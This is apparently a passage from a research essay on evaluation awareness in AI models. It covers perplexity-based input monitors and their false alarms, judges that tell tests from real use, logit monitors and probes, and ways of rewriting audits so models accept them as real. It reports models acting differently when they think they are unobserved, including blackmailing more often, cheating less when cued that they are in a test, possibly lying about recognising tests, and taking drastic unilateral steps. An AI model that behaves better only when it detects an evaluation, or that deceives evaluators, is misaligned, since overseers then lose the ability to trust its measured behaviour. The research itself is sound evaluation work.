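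Random identifiers, like the timestamps in a server log, have high perplexity under any model. If each character of an access key is equally likely to be any of 64 symbols, it carries 6 bits. If the tokeniser splits the key into two-character tokens, even a perfect model would average 12 bits per token, a perplexity of 4,096, which is more than twice NVIDIA's threshold of 1,846. Pasted logs and web addresses contain many strings like this, and windowed scoring makes them stand out just as it does gibberish.

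Other languages and dialects could also cause false alarms, but a better scoring model could learn to predict them. NVIDIA's monitor still uses a version of GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English web pages. A global service receives much of its traffic in other languages, and a monitor like this could flag a large part of that traffic as suspicious. Dialect spellings probably raise scores as typing errors do, but the size of the effect depends on how much of the dialect the scoring model has seen.

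Training the scoring model on the service's own traffic should prevent many of these false alarms. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) does this for computer security. It trains a language model on normal system logs and scores each new entry given the entries before it, so a strange-looking line that routinely follows another can still have low perplexity. The method still depends on attacks differing from normal work in vocabulary, syntax or sequence of events. Variation between ordinary inputs also remains a problem. In a test with only 21 examples, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varied so much that any threshold would produce many false alarms or many misses.

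### A hundred thousand false alarms

Suppose a service receives 10 million messages and one in 100,000 is abnormal in the way the operator cares about. An alarm that catches 90% of abnormal messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest gives these results:

- 100 abnormal messages × 90% = 90 true alarms
- 9,999,900 ordinary messages × 1% = 99,999 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is true. At one minute per alarm, reviewers would spend nearly 1,700 hours finding the 90 real cases. Even NVIDIA's rate of 0.04% would produce 4,000 false alarms. For half of all alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only nine ordinary messages in a million.

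The result depends heavily on how common abnormal messages are. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested part of their system on a stream in which 4.2% of prompts were attacks. At that rate, about 80% of the messages flagged in the example would be attacks. They chose 4.2% because toxic and unsafe inputs make up roughly 3% to 10% of real logs. But machine-optimised suffixes are probably far rarer than toxic messages.

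A monitor can still be useful as a first check that takes little compute. In the example, it would reduce 10 million messages to about 100,000 for a classifier that takes more compute. If the classifier also catches 90% of abnormal messages and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and the two checks make independent errors, 81 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain. This idealised example skips about 99% of calls to the classifier. On their test stream, Alshaalan and Rodrigues could skip between 34% and 42% of calls to a safety classifier with little loss in overall accuracy.

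Independence is unlikely, however, because a message that confuses one model may well confuse another. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of computer security, false alarms in production are rarely random and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as emergency repairs or newly installed programs. False alarms on chat messages may follow a similar pattern. If 2% of users write in a language that the scoring model barely knows, and the monitor flags half of their messages, those users alone produce a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

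Frequent users also trigger more false alarms. If each message has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, someone who sends 50 messages has a 39% chance of triggering at least one. *Let Them Steal* (2026) raises this concern about a different detector, which looks for attempts to copy a model. In simulations of 500 ordinary sessions of 50 queries each, one setting of that detector raised a false alarm in 4.2% of sessions.

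### Changes in the whole distribution

Scores can show that traffic has changed even when they are weak evidence about any single message. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of scores, such as this month's and last month's. For every possible score s, it computes the share of messages in each sample that score s or less, F₁(s) and F₂(s), then finds the largest difference between the two shares.

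D = maximum over s of |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

If the two samples each contain n independent messages from the same distribution, then for large n, D exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n) only about 5% of the time. For 10,000 messages per sample, that limit is 0.019. Suppose 10% of last month's messages had more than 5 bits of surprisal per token, and 13% of this month's do. D is then at least 0.03, which is strong evidence of a change. But about three-quarters of this month's messages above 5 bits would be expected without any change, so a high score is only weak evidence that a particular message reflects the change.

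A shift in the scores could come from a new group of users, a software client that sends logs, or an attack, and the test doesn't show which. For an evaluator, even an unexplained shift is a useful warning that last month's sample of traffic may no longer represent deployment. The absence of a shift is weaker evidence that the sample is still representative, because very different mixes of messages can have the same distribution of scores.

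The test also cannot replace an alarm on rare inputs. Adding one abnormal message per 100,000 changes D by at most 0.00001, and detecting a difference that small would take about 37 billion messages in each sample. Large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant, so an operator should look at the size of D as well as its significance. Because weekday and weekend traffic normally differ, the operator should compare Mondays with Mondays. Messages from one program are not independent, and thousands of copies of a template can look like a general shift. Sampling one message per account would reduce this effect.

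For continuous monitoring, an operator can use the running total that Alshaalan and Rodrigues apply to tokens within a prompt, known as CUSUM.

W(today) = max(0, W(yesterday) + Z − k)

Here Z is the day's average score, measured in standard deviations from its usual level, and k is an allowance for normal variation. An alarm sounds when W reaches a limit h. With k at 0.5 and h at 4, a lasting rise of one standard deviation would trigger the alarm in about eight days. A single day one standard deviation above the usual level would be unremarkable, since about one ordinary day in six is at least that high.

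### Unfamiliar inputs and worse answers

A high score does show that the text is unfamiliar to the scoring model. If that model also answers the message, its answer may be less reliable. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that training on next-word prediction should make models less accurate when a task, its input or its correct output is improbable, even if the task has one definite answer. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives some of GPT-4's accuracies.

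| What varied | Task | Probable version | Improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Encoding a sentence by shifting each letter 13 places | 21% | 11% |
| Output | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |

The input's probability mattered less than the output's, so a monitor that scores only inputs can miss much of the difficulty. For example, GPT-4 answered correctly when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but incorrectly when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. The two requests differ by a few characters, so their perplexities would probably be similar.

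Some errors replaced improbable text with more fluent text. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scrambled sentence and asked it to swap each article with the word before it, the model rewrote the sentence using different words. A similar error in deployment might change an unusual surname or part number into a more familiar one.

These accuracies are from 2023, and a current model can solve such puzzles by writing a short program. But in 2025, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found a related weakness. Models' internal signs of whether a statement is true became less reliable as the statement's wording became less familiar. An operator could therefore respond to a high score by checking the model's reply instead of blocking the sender.

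## Asking the model whether an input comes from a test or from real use

A perplexity monitor flags messages that a language model predicts poorly. In 2025, people discussing evaluation awareness on AI safety forums suggested that models might recognise tests in a similar way, because test prompts have unusual perplexity. The idea is attractive because a model already computes a probability for every possible next token as it processes a prompt, so it would need no special knowledge of tests. An evaluator could also hide a test just by adjusting its perplexity.

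Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this hypothesis, although one would be easy to design. An experimenter could match test prompts with real messages of equal perplexity, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues did with attacks, and check whether models can still tell them apart. The experimenter would first have to define "unusual", because the hypothesis would be hard to refute if very low and very high perplexity both counted as confirmation. A published test that the model has memorised should have very low perplexity, and a contrived scenario full of invented names may have very high perplexity.

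Indirect evidence suggests that a scenario's plot strongly affects whether a model takes it for a test. In 2025, researchers tried to make scenarios from the evaluator Apollo Research look real to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a typical scenario, an agent has one goal, learns that the company's management wants something else, and finds a file that controls the system overseeing it. Acting as a judge, the model estimated a 90% to 98% chance that the scenarios were tests. Another copy of the model then rewrote each scenario to remove whatever the judge had objected to, but three to five rewrites did not change the estimates. Combining further strategies lowered them only to between 80% and 90%. But when the rewriting copy no longer had to preserve the conflict between goals, the judge stopped taking the scenarios for tests.

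The same model wrote all of these versions, so their style was probably similar, but removing the conflict changed the verdict. Perplexity could also have changed with the plot, and the researchers didn't measure it.

### Ranking tests above real use

Most researchers simply ask a model whether an input comes from a test or from real use. According to Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models answer this in 2025, testing nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task.

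Suppose a judge gives two tests P(eval) scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two real conversations scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The test has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a test with a real conversation, so the AUROC is 0.75.

EvalDetectBench (Li and colleagues, 2026) updates this work with 746 transcripts and 12 judge models. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues wrote 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to search for the best combination of up to five for each judge. The fixed set had understated some models' ability by up to 0.08.

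The AUROCs in EvalDetectBench range from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Four open models score between 0.78 and 0.81. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model has the highest score. All of these models now have successors, which can probably tell tests from real use even better.

The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of judge. GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, or from a set of software problems. When asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it answered "evaluation" at least 89% of the time. Both answers are defensible, because these benchmarks contain the kind of work people need done. Averaging the two answers into a single score hides the difference between them, which an evaluator needs to see when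 deciding whether to change the task or how it is presented.

Verdicts also depend on which model wrote the assistant's side of a conversation. Li and colleagues took coding sessions from real use, each with one of six models as the assistant, and had all six models judge every session. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in P(eval), though ideally it would have explained none, since all the sessions were real. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like deployment, with P(eval) on average 0.155 lower than for the other writers.

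This effect can distort a comparison of judges. If most of the real conversations come from one model and most of the tests from another, a judge can score well by recognising a writing style. Replacing the last few messages with the judge's own replies didn't help much. Even with nine replaced, the difference between Claude's sessions and the others remained. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the judge's own model family where possible.

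The same experiment gives some evidence against a simple version of the perplexity hypothesis. Chat models often assign unusually high probability to their own text, as the earlier comparison of human and generated user turns showed. If low perplexity strongly affected the verdict, judges should score sessions from their own family very differently from other sessions, but the average scores were 0.498 for the same family and 0.521 for other families. This evidence is weak because a model may assign nearly as much probability to another chat model's text as to its own.

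### Real conversations that models call tests

Those two averages are also a warning about calibration. Every session came from real use, yet about half of the answers were "evaluation".

AUROC can't reveal this mistake, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

A judge with a high AUROC can still be wrong about most of the live transcripts it flags when tests are rare. Suppose its scores for tests and real conversations follow two normal curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.89. If it wrongly flags 5% of real conversations, it catches about 54% of tests. In a dataset that is half tests, 91% of the transcripts it flags are tests, but that share falls to about 10% if tests make up 1% of traffic.

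Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the realism of real conversations from 0 to 10. The ratings were bimodal, with clusters near both ends of the scale. The model confidently rated some real coding sessions as tests, including sessions that one of the researchers had run. A well-calibrated judge that makes such mistakes should give more ratings near the middle of the scale.

Bimodal ratings also make progress hard to measure. Suppose a model gives each scenario a 0.8 chance of being a test until the scenario is convincing enough, then gives it 0.2. If the average over many scenarios falls from 0.8 to 0.7, one scenario in six has dropped to 0.2 and the rest are still rated 0.8. An evaluator could spend weeks improving the rest without seeing their ratings change. Kissane and colleagues prefer the realism win rate partly because it changes more smoothly.

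Ivanov's 2025 comparison of black-box methods, which Li and colleagues cite for the disagreement it found, shows how much false alarms depend on the method. It gave each of five models only the system prompt and first user message from 976 transcripts in Needham and colleagues' collection. About half the transcripts came from benchmarks and half from real use. The table summarises the results.

| Method | Typical result |
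|---|---|
| Ask whether the prompt is a test | Four of the five models labelled most prompts as tests, including most of the real ones |
| Ask for the probability of a test | Much the same |
| Ask what the user's motive is, and have a second model look for mentions of testing | Fewer false alarms, but modest accuracy |
| Search the model's reasoning for mentions of testing | Almost every prompt counted as real |
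| Compare the probabilities of words such as "evaluation" and "real" as the first word of the reply | Near chance for one model, and a strong bias towards "test" for another |

The first two methods use almost the same question, but they often gave different results for the same prompt. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.16 to 0.75 across the five models. Using up to 25 versions of the questions instead of five didn't significantly change the agreement, so noise from too few questions isn't a good explanation for the differences.

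The last method mostly failed because the first token didn't give a usable probability for the answer. DeepSeek R1 splits "Evaluation" into "E" and "valuation", so the first token's probability covers every reply that starts with that "E". For several other models, the words weren't among the 20 most probable first tokens, which are all that most providers reveal. Token probabilities work better when the researcher first asks for a classification and allows only two short answers.

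### How the question raises suspicion

Users rarely ask a model whether a conversation is a test, so the question is evidence to the model that the conversation might be one, and perhaps that tests are common in the set it came from.

Asking can change the model's estimate a lot, even if the model reasons perfectly. The famous exam question in the opening section had a 28% chance of being real when 1% of inputs were tests, but only a 0.4% chance when half were. If a model takes being asked as a sign that it is looking at a research dataset, it might reasonably lower its estimate just as much, although it has learned nothing new about the prompt itself.

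Asking indirectly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In early trials of the motive question in Ivanov's comparison, models labelled around 25% of prompts as tests only because a question about the user's intentions seemed like something an examiner would ask. The second model therefore had instructions to ignore that reason, but that reason still appeared in about 5% of cases.

Li and colleagues use AUROC partly because asking the question may itself make the model more likely to answer "test". If the question raises the odds of "test" by the same factor for every transcript, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But it might raise the odds more for an unusual real conversation than for an obvious exam question, which the model would have labelled correctly anyway, and this could change the ranking. Measuring this would require a question that doesn't raise the odds, and Li and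 colleagues acknowledge that prompting can't provide one.

They also assume that models answer honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. A model could call a test real so that evaluators would trust the test, and the model's answer would then no longer be an upper limit on its awareness of being tested.

### The probability of a remark the model didn't make

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes remark in it that they may be in a test. Counting these remarks avoids the loaded question of whether an input is a test, but misses suspicion that the model doesn't express. As a compromise, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, developed a logit monitor, which measures how likely the model was to make such a remark.

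1. Give the model a prompt and let it write its reasoning. One sampled response is called a rollout.
2. At the end of each sentence of the reasoning, insert "The user might be testing" and read the probability that the model gives each token of it.
3. Multiply these probabilities, which gives the chance that the model would have written those words at that point.
4. Take the highest value in the rollout as the prompt's score, and compare it with the scores of other prompts.

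Suppose that on one prompt the five words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.00003. On another prompt, "might" has a probability of 0.002 and "testing" 0.005, with the rest unchanged, so the product is 0.0000003. The model is then 100 times more likely to make the remark on the first prompt than on the second. Neither product is the probability that the prompt is a test, because both also depend on how often the model uses this exact phrase.

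The main experiment used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The test prompts came from Fortress, a benchmark about risks to national security and public safety, and the prompts from real use came from WildChat. With a single rollout per prompt, the logit monitor separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the model's actual remarks about being tested reached only 0.75, even with 100 rollouts per prompt. The monitor also worked before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.74, or 0.83 when the inserted sentence was "This is clearly a test".

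The score depended mostly on the prompt. On Fortress, whether a particular rollout contained a remark about testing explained only 0.4% of the variance in the scores, while whether the prompt ever led to such a remark in 100 rollouts explained 24.9%. So if a model mentions a test in one response out of 50, the other 49 are probably just as suspect.

The logit monitor is a more successful use of surprisal than the perplexity hypothesis. It is very similar to one of the 2025 forum suggestions, which was to tell a model that it was in a simulation and measure the statement's surprisal. The monitor scores the remark given the prompt, p(y | x), so the score doesn't directly include the timestamps and odd names that dominate the prompt's own likelihood.

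The choice of prompts limits what the 0.79 means, however, because Fortress prompts concern dangerous subjects and most WildChat prompts don't. A model that treats any mention of a weapon as a sign of a test would separate the two sets well. Running the monitor on harmful requests from real users would show how much of the signal comes from dangerous subject matter alone. The monitor also has no corresponding measure for real use, so it can't produce a ratio between the two explanations, a test and real use. A brief attempt to add one, using a sentence such as "I am in deployment", produced nothing useful because models rarely write that a request is genuine.

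An activation probe uses the numbers that a model computes while processing a prompt, rather than the words it writes. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of short statements, one about talking to a real user and the other about talking to an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in the model's activations. They then scored other prompts by how far their activations pointed in the direction of that average difference. In all six open models they tested, the best layer separated real messages from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe's score for a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer.

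This disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, which leaves little variation for any probe to predict. Adding the pattern to a model's activations made the model remark on testing more often, so the pattern has some connection to those remarks.

### Rewriting a test until the model accepts it

A model that can recognise tests can also help disguise them. Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a procedure called critique refinement for Petri, an open-source auditing tool. A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, which specifies the behaviour the auditor should test.

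Before each of the auditor's actions takes effect, a copy of the target reads it and explains what makes it look artificial. The auditor uses this explanation to rewrite the action. A copy of the target then compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. This can repeat for several rounds, and the auditor can refine several candidates in parallel.

In one variant, the copy of the target judges each version separately. It reads the transcript so far and must answer A for an audit or D for a deployment. The verdict comes from the probabilities it assigns to these two answers.

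P(deployment) = p(D) / [ p(A) + p(D) ]

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.2 to D, the verdict is 25%. The auditor continues with the version that has the highest value. The table shows the results after 11 rounds of refinement per action. The awareness score, from 0% to 100%, is a judge model's rating of how strongly the target says it is in a test.

| Target | Realism win rate, before | After | Awareness score, before | After |
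|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% | 24% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% | 19% | under 1% |

Opus 4.7 had almost stopped mentioning tests, but when a researcher showed it an audit beside a real conversation, it still picked out the audit in 89% of cases. An evaluator who tracked only its remarks about tests would underestimate its ability to tell them from real use.

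The calibration of the verdict hardly matters here, because the auditor only needs to find the better of two versions. In a comparison on Sonnet 4.6 with four rounds, choosing by P(deployment) raised the win rate from 12% to 29%, comparing two versions directly raised it to 30%, and asking the model to write down a probability raised it to 37%.

Most of the gain came from the critiques. Refining one action 16 times raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 34%, whereas choosing among up to eight unrefined candidates barely changed it. A critique identifies a fault that can be fixed in the next version. Choosing among candidates doesn't help when they all have the same faults, and extra candidates mostly repeat the auditor's usual ones.

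Running longer audits on a similar budget and keeping the most realistic branch worked less well, and selection inflated the scores. On Sonnet 4.6, the chosen branches had a win rate of 26% on the real conversations that Ahlqvist and colleagues had used to choose them, but 18% on other conversations, compared with 9% for an ordinary audit. On Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2% of an ordinary audit, so all of the apparent improvement was selection error.

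Critique refinement made audits follow their seed instructions less closely, which the realism scores don't measure. The easiest way to make an audit look like real use is to stop testing anything suspicious, so Ahlqvist and colleagues had judge models rate each audit's adherence to its seed instruction from 0 to 1. As they added rounds, adherence fell from 0.82 to 0.55 for Opus 4.7, and from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5 as the target and direct comparison of versions.

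Researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time to find out why GPT-5.5's audits drifted so much. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the audit's specific goal about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to advise on high-stakes actions, which limited the gain in realism but kept those actions in the audit.

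The realism gains also appeared in audits that followed their instructions. Among seeds where refinement didn't reduce adherence, the win rate rose from 5% to 14% for Opus 4.7 and from 13% to 37% for Sonnet 4.6. So drift from the instructions isn't the main explanation for the higher scores, but an evaluator still has to discard or repair audits that no longer test what they should.

A separate technique, the Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness (DISH), runs the target inside a real coding-agent harness, such as Claude Code, while the auditor controls what the target receives. A harness is the software that supplies an agent's system prompt, tools and reminders. On a set of coding audits, DISH raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21% and for GPT-5.5 from 0.1% to 3%. Adding critique refinement raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%. DISH alone did not reduce the targets' remarks about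 testing.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, so that each task was exactly what a user had asked for, and compared each audit with the original session. Neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. An audit that starts with a real request can still produce a conversation that the model classifies as artificial, because the auditor has to make up everything after the first message.

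### Whether the verdict changes behaviour

Evaluators try to disguise their tests because they expect a model to behave differently when it recognises one. An early experiment, by Anthropic in 2025, strongly suggested that this happens. Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone to get what it wanted, and it did so in 6% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was a test and 54% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real.

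But the experimenters didn't assign those conclusions, so something else about a response, such as how cautiously the model had begun to reason, could have affected both the conclusion and the decision. To isolate the conclusion's effect, an experimenter has to change only the information the model has about the test.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved it in opposite directions.

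They also compared tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved well when they noticed an evaluation. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work. Asking the agent whether it is in a test would not reveal this mistake, because it can answer correctly and still be wrong about what the test measures.

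A result from a week later seems to contradict this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models in a honeypot, an environment that offers a tempting way to cheat. When one line added at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

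The two findings may be compatible. The line in the honeypot indicated that the model was in a test and hinted that the test was about its behaviour. An agent in a honeypot could easily infer the test's objective from that, and Hsu and Arnesen found that knowing the objective has a large effect. Fable 5.2 may also be better than earlier models at using such a hint. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and covered one environment, and the added line was the one that had looked most telling in earlier tests. Adding a line that mentions a benchmark without hinting at its subject would help decide between these explanations.

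Making audits more realistic has mixed effects on behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found that it didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks. After critique refinement, ratings of concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute this largely to changes in the content of the audits. Refinement replaced blunt harmful requests with subtler, gradually escalating ones that Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with. It also removed the combination of documented wrongdoing, an order to stand down and nobody to consult that had led GPT-5.5 to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. These changes could alter behaviour even if the model's verdict on whether the input was a test had stayed the same.

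Companies report how often models recognise tests more readily than they report how this affects the models' behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema examines the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the assessment gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't work out from the 43% alone how to adjust the other results.

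### What the verdict says about users

Asking a model whether an input comes from a test or from real use gives direct evidence of how the model classifies that input, although the question can distort the answer. This helps an evaluator who worries that the model will behave well only when observed. If the model classifies an audit as real use, and the probe and the logit monitor agree, the evaluator has some reason to think that the model didn't change its behavior because of the test.

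The model's answer is much weaker evidence of what users send. Even before refinement, Haiku 4.5 judged Petri's audits to be more realistic than real conversations in 66% of comparisons, although no user had written any of the audits. Critique refinement raised this to 83%. A rate above 50% means that the model finds the audits more convincing than real conversations, so raising it further can't make the audits more like real traffic in any way that could be confirmed from logs.

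The opposite error, labeling real messages as tests, can make risk estimates too low. Suppose harmful requests make up 1% of a service's messages, and the model labels 80% of these requests and 5% of other messages as tests. If an evaluator builds a test set from real messages and keeps only those the model labels as real, about 0.2% of the set will be harmful. If the model fails on one harmful request in 100 and never on anything else, the true rate is 100 failures per million messages, but the estimate from the filtered set would be about 21.

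## Measuring realism against real traffic

An evaluator with records of real use can check a model's judgments of realism against them. The evaluator can also build tests from the records, which leaves less for a model to judge.

### From a classifier's score to a likelihood ratio

One way to use records is to train a classifier on a set of real transcripts and a set of test transcripts. If a share s of the training transcripts are real, and the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of being real, then

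p(x | D) / p(x | T) ≈ [ c(x) / (1 − c(x)) ] × [ (1 − s) / s ]

The second factor corrects for how many transcripts of each kind the researcher happened to collect. Unlike a ratio of two language models' probabilities, this estimate only requires learning which features differ between the two sets.

Suppose half of the training transcripts are real, and the classifier gives a message a 20% chance of being real. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. On a service where 99% of inputs are real, the odds that the message is real are 99 × 0.25, or about 25 to 1, which is a 96% chance.

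Labelled records can also correct a general-purpose model's estimates. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. Real transcripts received an average score of 0.807, which is far too high, but most tests scored even higher. A cut-off of 0.95 correctly classified 90.0% of the tests and 91.8% of the real transcripts. A score above the cut-off is therefore about 11 times as likely for a test as for a real transcript, and a score below it is about nine times as likely for a real transcript as for a test. Both ratios are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same transcripts.

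These ratios apply only to inputs that resemble the labelled ones. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that separates the two sets, even one that has little to do with realism. Williams and colleagues read GPT-5.2's reasoning as it sorted transcripts and found that most of its judgements seemed to depend on format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. A classifier that had learned to rely on that file name would accept a test that used a different one.

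For an input unlike anything in either set, both probabilities are close to zero and the data provide almost no evidence about their ratio, but the classifier still outputs a number. Test sets also contain many scenarios in which an agent discovers a crime, while records of use may contain none, so a classifier will learn to label these scenarios as tests and would mislabel the first real one.

### Comparing audits with real sessions

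To compute the realism win rate, Kissane and colleagues have a judge model compare each audit with every transcript in a set of real ones. If the judge orders transcripts consistently, the win rate is the audit's percentile among the real transcripts. Real transcripts from the same source should therefore average 50%, but a single real transcript can score anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The auditor in Petri normally has to invent the target's system prompt, tools and code. Kissane and colleagues gave it a library of real ones to copy or adapt. They tested this on five scenarios in which a coding agent has to fix a bug, but one of the tests is impossible to pass and the user has asked the agent not to change the tests. Across 50 audits per condition, the library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often, but it flagged inconsistent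 tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase gives the auditor more to keep track of.

The real transcripts in this comparison were 25 coding sessions by one of the researchers, so 32.8% measures how closely the audits resemble one person's work. Kissane and colleagues also tried asking the judge to find one audit among many real transcripts. They abandoned this partly because the judge seemed to look for the odd one out. For example, it picked an audit for being longer than the surrounding WildChat conversations, although many real conversations are long.

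The library did little for a scenario in which an agent learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Audits that used the library had a win rate near 0% against a mixed set of 30 real transcripts. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19.3%.

It isn't clear how high the win rate should be. Harmful requests from real users also score badly when Sonnet 4.5 is the judge, and conversations with users in vulnerable or unusual situations score between those requests and routine coding. An audit with a harmful subject could therefore have a win rate well below 50% and still be as convincing as a real conversation on that subject. The bias was weaker with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, so the right target also depends on the judge.

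### Suspicion of the task and suspicion of the environment

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task, such as an opportunity to sabotage safety research, from suspicion caused by the environment, which includes the simulated user and tool results. To separate the two, the UK AI Security Institute researchers logged their colleagues' use of Claude Code, summarised the task in each session, and ran the same tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code.

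| | Ordinary tasks | Opportunities for sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Real environment | Logged sessions at the institute | No records |
| Simulated environment | The same tasks, simulated | The institute's test scenarios |

On ordinary tasks, the simulated sessions were hard to distinguish from real ones. Given one logged and one simulated session, the most accurate model identified the simulated one 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. In the sabotage scenarios, all the models tested this way could still identify the test transcript, and they often mentioned the high stakes in their explanations. *It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes a similar cue in short prompts that combine a clear conflict of goals with outside pressure, which are extremely common in evaluations and rare in real life.

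Souly and colleagues think that a model's suspicion of the task may be unavoidable, because developers probably don't yet use models in many of the situations that worry evaluators most. They add that this matters less if the same tasks also occur in deployment, since the model would be just as suspicious there and the test would still represent its behaviour. This is a fair point about tasks that do occur in deployment, but nobody can check whether tests of the other tasks are representative, because the cell for them in the table is empty.

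The realism filter in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) deals mainly with the environment. A second model reads each of the auditor's actions before the target receives it, and asks for a rewrite if the action seems implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, for example by adding specific names and places and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. For Claude models, remarks about being tested fell by a median of 37.2% with the filter alone, 21.7% with the revised scenarios alone and 47.3% with both.

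The filter relies on a model's idea of realism and needs no records, so anyone can use it, but that idea can be wrong in the same ways as the target's. After the changes, several targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because some models had missed the opportunities, which were better hidden. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic audit may therefore only mean that the target missed the chance to misbehave.

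### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

An audit may look artificial because a chat model wrote the user's messages. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a companion study to Kissane and colleagues' work, tested whether better imitations of users' messages would help. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short descriptions of real first messages from WildChat. Base models then learned to produce each message from its description, either through further training or from many examples in the prompt. The base models' messages were much harder to distinguish from real ones than Haiku's own attempts.

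The researchers let the Petri auditor use one of these generators, Llama 3.1 405B with examples in its prompt, in audits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The win rate of the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to parity with real messages, but the win rate of whole transcripts did not improve.

The judge's reasoning helps explain why. With the generator, the judge objected to unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%. But it still often objected to the harmful subject and to an overly neat story, such as one in which a user in a mental health crisis steadily escalates and tests the assistant's logic at each step. The auditor still controlled the plot because it had to describe each message for the generator.

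An evaluator can't establish that a conversation is realistic by checking its messages one at a time. The conversation's likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for its messages, each one given the messages before it. If each of ten messages is 1.3 times as likely in a test as in real use, each is only weak evidence of a test, but together they favour a test by a factor of about 14. A message can also be ordinary on its own but odd as a reply to the one before.

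The judge's two remaining objections to the audits were harmful content and a neat story. When it mistook a real WildChat conversation for the audit, it often cited harmful content but rarely cited a neat story. Neat stories therefore seem to be a real fault in the audits, while the objection to harmful content partly reflects the judge's bias.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

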